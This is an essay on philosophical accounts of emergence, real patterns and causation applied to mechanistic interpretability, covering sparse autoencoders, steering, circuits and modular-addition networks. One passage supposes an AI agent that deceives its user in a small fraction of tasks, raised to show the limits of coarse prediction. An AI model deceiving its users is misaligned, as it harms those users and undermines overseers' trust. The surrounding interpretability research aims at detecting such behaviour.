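In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the level below. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad had already held in 1925 that the parts completely determine an emergent property, but that nobody could deduce it from knowledge of those parts in isolation or in other wholes. On this view, an extra law of nature must connect the two levels.

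A trained network's behaviour leaves nothing for such a law to determine, because the weights, the input and the random seed fix the output. The seed settles any random choice between possible next tokens. In practice, two runs with the same settings can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. This is also a low-level cause, and engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order.

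A network would show evidence of strong emergence if its output departed from its own arithmetic whenever it entered some high-level state. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in the idea that high-level configurations could have their own laws, but he does not know whether any do, and he considers quantum measurement the most likely case. In a 1990 note appended to the text, he lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties can be deduced from their low-level ones.

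Strong emergence could still apply to consciousness, which Chalmers considers the one clear case. In his view, facts about what it feels like to be a system do not follow from any physical facts. If he is right, experiments on a model's activations and outputs could not by themselves settle whether it is conscious, even if they gave a complete account of its computation.

The weights also do not determine whether what a model represents is true, because truth depends on the world outside the model. This is not a sign of strong emergence, since a description that includes both the weights and the relevant facts about the world determines whether the representation is true without a new law.

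### Behaviour that only simulation reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and proposes weak emergence as a replacement. A property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The R pentomino is a starting pattern of five living cells that grows and throws off debris. The only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it becomes stable after 1,103 steps. Bedau holds that the need for simulation comes from the system, not from human limits, so even a being with unlimited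 intelligence would have to simulate it, though it could do so faster.

Training a network resembles this closely. Gradient descent applies one update rule thousands of times, and Nanda and colleagues, who decoded the modular-addition network, could not predict when its performance would jump. A single pass through a trained transformer is a weaker match because it takes a fixed number of layers. Generating a long answer fits better than a single pass because each new token depends on the ones already written, so the work of simulating the process grows with the length of the text.

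No one has proved that a shortcut is impossible in any of these cases. Bedau admits that he has no proof even for the R pentomino and relies on the fact that no one has found a shortcut. That is weaker evidence for language models, since researchers have had only a few years to look.

Chalmers uses "weak emergence" for a different idea, that a high-level fact is unexpected given the low-level rules. By that definition, the rotation method in the modular-addition network became less emergent once researchers understood it. In his 1990 note, he suggests a refined definition, that emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. He wanted this to include neural networks and exclude ordinary computer programs, whose complexity comes from the programmer. Whether a large trained model qualifies depends on whether its weights count as part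 of its organisation. Its wiring is simple and repetitive, but its billions of weights are not, because training has adjusted each one separately.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition counts some noise as emergent. A grid of cells can pass from one patternless state to another, and predicting the exact result may require simulation, but few people would call that result emergent. She therefore also requires the state to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

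Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. She says that naming the black cells takes 29 bits instead of 144. But naming one cell out of 144 takes about 7 bits, so listing all 28 takes about 200, more than the original 144. A more efficient code needs about 106, so the grid is compressible, but by much less than she claims.

A deeper problem with her measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is that it counts only the length of the shortest program that produces the data and ignores how long that program takes to run. "Start with the R pentomino and apply the rules 100 times" is a very short description of a messy grid. Similarly, anyone who has a model's weights can describe its output by giving the prompt and the seed. A test of this kind counts almost any long output as compressible, unless it also requires the description to be quick to use or to help with prediction.

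### When a short explanation counts for and against emergence

Suppose a short high-level explanation predicts what a model will do. On the coarse-graining account, which looks for a simple summary that makes the details unnecessary, this is evidence of emergence. On Bedau's account it seems to be evidence against, because we can now predict the behaviour without a simulation. Three cases show how the accounts come apart:

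| Case | Does deriving it require simulation? | Is there a short predictive summary? | Emergent for Bedau? | Emergent by coarse-graining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers of the modular-addition network | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outputs of a network built to compute a cryptographic hash, which scrambles text into apparently random digits | Probably | Apparently not | Probably | No |
| Evolving mutation rates in a simulated population | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |

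The last case, from Bedau, is a model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures inherit rules for finding food and, in one version, their own mutation rate. Over many generations, the rates fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When the researchers scrambled every creature's food-finding genes, the rates rose while the population relearned to find food, then fell back. The pattern is simple, but Bedau and his colleagues discovered it by running the simulation many times, and he sees no way to derive it from the rules alone.

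How someone obtained the short explanation therefore matters. Under Bedau's definition, a property is not weakly emergent if it can be derived from the low-level rules without simulation. It can still be weakly emergent if people run the system, notice a regularity and use it to predict. The explanation of modular addition counts against weak emergence because the weights and some trigonometry are enough to show that the network adds. The board representation in Othello-GPT does not count against it in the same way, since researchers found it by training probes on activations from many games.

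Most explanations of language models resemble the Othello case. Researchers build an attribution graph from a run of the model on the prompt, so the graph explains an output they already have. The two accounts conflict only when someone can derive the summary from the weights alone, which has so far happened mainly in small networks.

### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to run it step by step. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without stepping through every moment, but many ecosystems may allow no such shortcut. In 2022, critics of circuit-level research applied this idea to advanced AI. An AI agent and its environment continually change each other, much as organisms and ecosystems do, so the critics expect the two together to be irreducible. If they are right, the most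 efficient way to learn what an agent will do is to run it in that exact environment, and a map of its circuits will not help much. They compare circuit-level research to the Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate a brain from the bottom up at great expense and made little progress towards an accurate causal model.

The argument is compatible with coarse predictions. Ecologists, for example, can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, even though nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap. Such predictions are limited in scope and often give only the direction of a change. The critics accept this and recommend simple safety measures based on coarse models, such as restricting what an agent can do.

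Their analogy makes irreducibility plausible for long interactions but does not establish it. Even if the whole process is irreducible, some of its properties may be easy to derive. In the Game of Life, for example, it is easy to see that a sparse scattering of stable blocks will never produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid.

Understanding a mechanism can also reveal a type of failure without letting us predict each instance. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how CLIP, an image model, classified an apple with a label reading "phone" stuck on it as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and suggests that other labels will cause similar mistakes. Kästner and Crook concede that such knowledge will not let us predict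 precisely what a model does in society.

Coarse predictions are least useful for rare, high-stakes events, which both mechanistic and systems-level researchers would like to catch. For example, researchers can't use a reliable forecast that an agent will deceive its user in 1 of 10,000 tasks to identify which task it will be. The reply to the argument from irreducibility therefore works much better for predictions about averages and tendencies than for predictions of individual rare events.

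### Patterns that compress and predict

Daniel Dennett's account concerns whether a pattern is real, and it does not require simulation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) wanted to explain in what sense beliefs exist, and he compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful. According to the philosopher McAllister, the two criteria for a real pattern are economy of description and projectability (the pattern continues to hold in new cases).

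His example, which Bedau and Humphreys include in their anthology on emergence, is a set of six pictures. Each has 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, and the amount of random noise ranges from 1% to 50% across the pictures. One can describe each picture by stating the block pattern and then listing the exceptions. With 1% noise, the exceptions take about 73 bits. With 25% they take about 730, and with 50% they take 900, one for every dot, so the pattern has disappeared.

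Sparse autoencoders fit Dennett's account well. They reproduce most of what matters in an activation vector from about 40 dictionary entries and treat the rest as noise. Dennett allows two people to find different patterns in the same data if they tolerate different amounts of noise. On his view, it is unsurprising that dictionaries of different sizes give different features, and this doesn't show that the features are unreal.

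James Ladyman and Don Ross found this too permissive. As Berenstain explains, they also require a real pattern to carry information that would otherwise be lost, which excludes an object made of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower. Researchers could apply this test to dictionary entries. An entry for blue squares would be real if the model treated blue squares in a way that the separate entries for "blue" and "square" didn't predict, and redundant otherwise.

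A pattern can meet all these conditions without being a cause. The "Spanish" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts well whether the model will continue a passage in Spanish, but swapping it for the "French" direction did not change the language of the continuation. A pattern that compresses and predicts is therefore real in Dennett's sense, but showing that it drives the model's behaviour requires an intervention.

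### Wholes that are not sums

William Wimsatt defines emergence by contrast with properties that merely add up, which he calls aggregative. The mass of a pile of stones is an example. A property is aggregative if it meets four conditions:

- It stays the same when parts change places or similar parts replace them.
- It changes only in amount when someone adds or removes parts.
- It stays the same when someone divides the system differently and puts it back together.
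- The parts do not help or hinder one another's contributions.

For Wimsatt, a property is emergent to the extent that it fails these conditions. An emergent property in this sense can still have a complete explanation in terms of the parts.

A network's number of weights is aggregative. The vectors that heads and MLPs add to the residual stream also add up, but their effects on behaviour usually do not. In the earlier example of self-repair, removing a head that adds 2 to a score lowers it by only 0.2, because a backup makes up the rest. If removing the backup alone changes nothing, removing both lowers the score by 2, ten times the sum of the separate effects. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small behave much like this.

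By this standard, almost everything interesting about a network is emergent, as is almost everything about a bicycle. The account is more useful as a checklist, because researchers using it must say which condition fails and for which division into parts. For example, self-repair violates the last condition.

### More is different

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that each new level of complexity needs its own concepts and laws. His main illustrations involve broken symmetry, where the laws favour no particular outcome but the system settles into one. Rizi gives the example of a fridge magnet. Above about 450°C, its electrons point in all directions and cancel out. Below that temperature, they line up in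 a single direction, even though the laws treat every direction alike.

The modular-addition network is similar. All 56 possible frequencies are equivalent in the task, because multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any one of them into any other. But the trained network uses only five. The random starting weights and the random selection of training sums must determine which five, since the task doesn't favor any. People also needed the concept of a rotation at a particular frequency to understand the result, and that concept appears nowhere in the training rule.

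The comparison between grokking and physical phase transitions has limits. Very different materials follow the same laws near the critical temperature, but researchers have not established anything similar for grokking, or even that it is a true phase transition. Rizi also warns that broken symmetry accounts for only some kinds of emergence.

Anderson's more general point, that complete knowledge of the parts doesn't bring understanding of the whole, fits networks very well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers know a network's low-level facts exactly and can change any of them, but still don't understand the system. McKenzie suggests looking for that understanding at an intermediate scale, since the key step in physics is often to find one at which new entities appear and interact only weakly. Features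 and circuits are candidates for such entities in a network, but the evidence that they interact weakly is mixed, because features share directions and circuits have backups.

### Can a direction be a cause?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges the claim that high-level properties cause things. Suppose that a model answers "8" because it represents a spider. Given the weights, its exact activation values at that moment are also sufficient for the answer. The answer does not have two independent causes, unlike the death of someone hit by two fatal bullets at once. So either the representation of the spider is nothing over and above those values, or it does not cause the answer.

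James Woodward and other interventionists reply that a cause is something one could change to change the effect. Many slightly different activation vectors would represent a spider. If all of them lead to "8", the answer depends on whether the model represents a spider or an ant, not on the exact numbers. Kim's defenders object that no one can change the representation while holding the activations fixed, so no experiment isolates the representation's contribution. Woodward answers that it makes no sense to hold the activations fixed, because the representation consists of them.

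In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, exchanging the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from "8" to "6". That is enough for interventionists to call the variable a cause, since changing it had the predicted effect. The result doesn't refute Kim, and no steering experiment could, because steering works by altering the activations, and Kim would say that the new activations produced the new answer.

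Experiments can still test whether the high-level variable is the right one to name as the cause. Researchers could keep the strength of the "spider" direction fixed, vary everything else in the activations, and see whether the answer stays the same. If it changes, the representation was only part of the cause. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this test when they held a concept's J-lens values fixed and found that the rest of its vector changed the answer in only 6% of cases.

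The exclusion argument is also weaker against directions than it first appears. The axes of a residual stream are arbitrary, so one can rotate them until the "spider" direction is an axis. The strength of that direction is then one of the numbers in the vector, not a separate cause competing with them. Kim accepted high-level causes of this kind, which are identical to some arrangement of the parts. The argument is stronger against looser properties, such as dishonesty, that many unrelated activation patterns might produce.

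It also does not favour circuits over directions. A neuron's activation is a high-level property of the voltages in a chip, and the same model can run on chips of different designs. If lower-level causes mean that a direction has no effects of its own, the same is true of an attention head. Bedau avoids the problem by accepting downward causation only in a weak form, in which a whole affects its parts through the activity of those parts.

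### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel take organisation to be how the parts are arranged in space and time and how they affect one another. In the names circuit, for example, the heads that detect the repeated name have to come before the name movers. If the same heads were in the reverse order, the name movers would not receive the information about which name to ignore.

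Kästner and Crook describe finding a system's organisation through decomposition, which divides a behaviour into simpler functions, and localisation, which assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition then rebuilds the system to check the result.

Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. This is strong evidence for the description, because a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy.

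Mechanisms in this sense exist at many levels. A firing neuron is a component of a brain circuit, and opening and closing ion channels are components of the neuron's firing. Williams and colleagues conclude that no level is more mechanistic or more real than the others. Following Bechtel, they recommend looking "down, around and up" at the parts, their organisation and the larger system around them. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, since the best one depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. They therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

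If a direction in the activations of thousands of units can be a component, a study can use both circuits and populations, which removes part of the disagreement. This also answers critics who assume that a mechanistic explanation must start from single neurons.

Mechanisms can exist at a high level, but not every high-level model is mechanistic, so part of the disagreement remains. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish mechanistic models from descriptive ones, which capture a regularity but not the causal structure behind it. The formula that relates a model's loss to its width is descriptive, and so is a synergy score for an attention head. The J-lens is an intermediate case, since it shows that a model goes from 21 to 42 to 49 but not how.

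Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that people can find short, accurate accounts of the parts of a very complex system. Defining "mechanism" more broadly doesn't resolve this practical doubt. Calling representation engineering a search for high-level mechanisms would rename their proposal without showing that its components interact in a way anyone can describe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanation more narrowly, requiring it to be falsifiable, to refer to real entities and to give a continuous causal chain. A steering vector alone fails the last condition, and so does an attribution graph with large error nodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network contains a single ideal explanation, which human explanations match more or less closely. But Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed the causal tests on the same small network, which is hard to reconcile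 with a single ideal explanation.

### Different weights, same representation

A property is multiply realisable if different low-level arrangements can produce it. Philosophers have long used this idea to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. Creatures with very different brains might all feel pain, in which case pain is not identical to any one type of brain state.

Multiple realisation is easy to produce in neural networks. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, gives a network with different weights that computes exactly the same function. With 512 neurons, there are more than 10 to the power of 1,000 such versions. These cases are trivial because the networks all work in the same way, just as corkscrews of different colours do. The hand-built curve detector is more interesting because its builder copied the organisation but not the weights. The seven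 language models that learned similar representations of the Othello board are also more interesting.

If networks with different weights have the same representation, an explanation in terms of that representation applies to all of them, while one in terms of particular weights applies to only one. This is a good reason to study representations, and it fits the coarse-graining account. It does not support strong emergence, because each network's weights still determine its representation.

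Kim also raised a problem for the argument from multiple realisation. Jade is two different minerals, so a discovery about one sample may not hold for the next. Similarly, if a representation is realised by different mechanisms in different models, findings about it in one model may not hold in another. Similarity scores can't rule this out because they compare only activations. A better test would be to steer one model along a direction found in another, after matching the two spaces on unrelated examples. If the same intervention has the same effects in many models, the representation is a unified kind for the purposes of prediction.

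Kästner and Crook are optimistic about such transfer. They cite Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should end up with similar functional organisation, because hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones. If the principle holds, larger models would use increasingly similar methods even though their weights differ. The evidence on language models is not yet clear. GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to use different circuits even for the names task, but that task is easy, so this is consistent with the principle.

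### What would count against each account

Researchers can use all these methods without holding any theory of emergence. But when they offer a result as evidence of emergence, or of a real high-level cause, they rely on one of the accounts above. For each of these claims, there is a possible result that would count against it.

| Methods | Account they presuppose | Result that would count against the claim |
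|---|---|---|
| Ablation, activation patching and attribution graphs | Mechanism: organised parts produce the behaviour | A copy built to the same description behaves differently, or removing parts has effects the description does not predict |
| Sparse autoencoders | Real patterns: a pattern is real if it compresses and predicts | The entries stop predicting on new texts, or add nothing to the predictions of simpler entries |
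| Steering and swapping directions | Interventionism: a high-level variable is a cause if changing it changes the effect | Activations with the same value along the direction lead to different behaviour |
| Probes, geometry and other searches for summary variables | Coarse-graining, and Anderson's view that each level has its own laws | Details beneath the summary improve the prediction |
| Joint ablation and measures of synergy | Non-aggregativity: the whole is not the sum of its parts | The separate effects add up to the joint effect, or the synergy disappears under an equally natural division into parts |
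| Running the model and cataloguing what it does | Weak emergence in Bedau's sense | Someone derives the behaviour from the weights without simulating the model |
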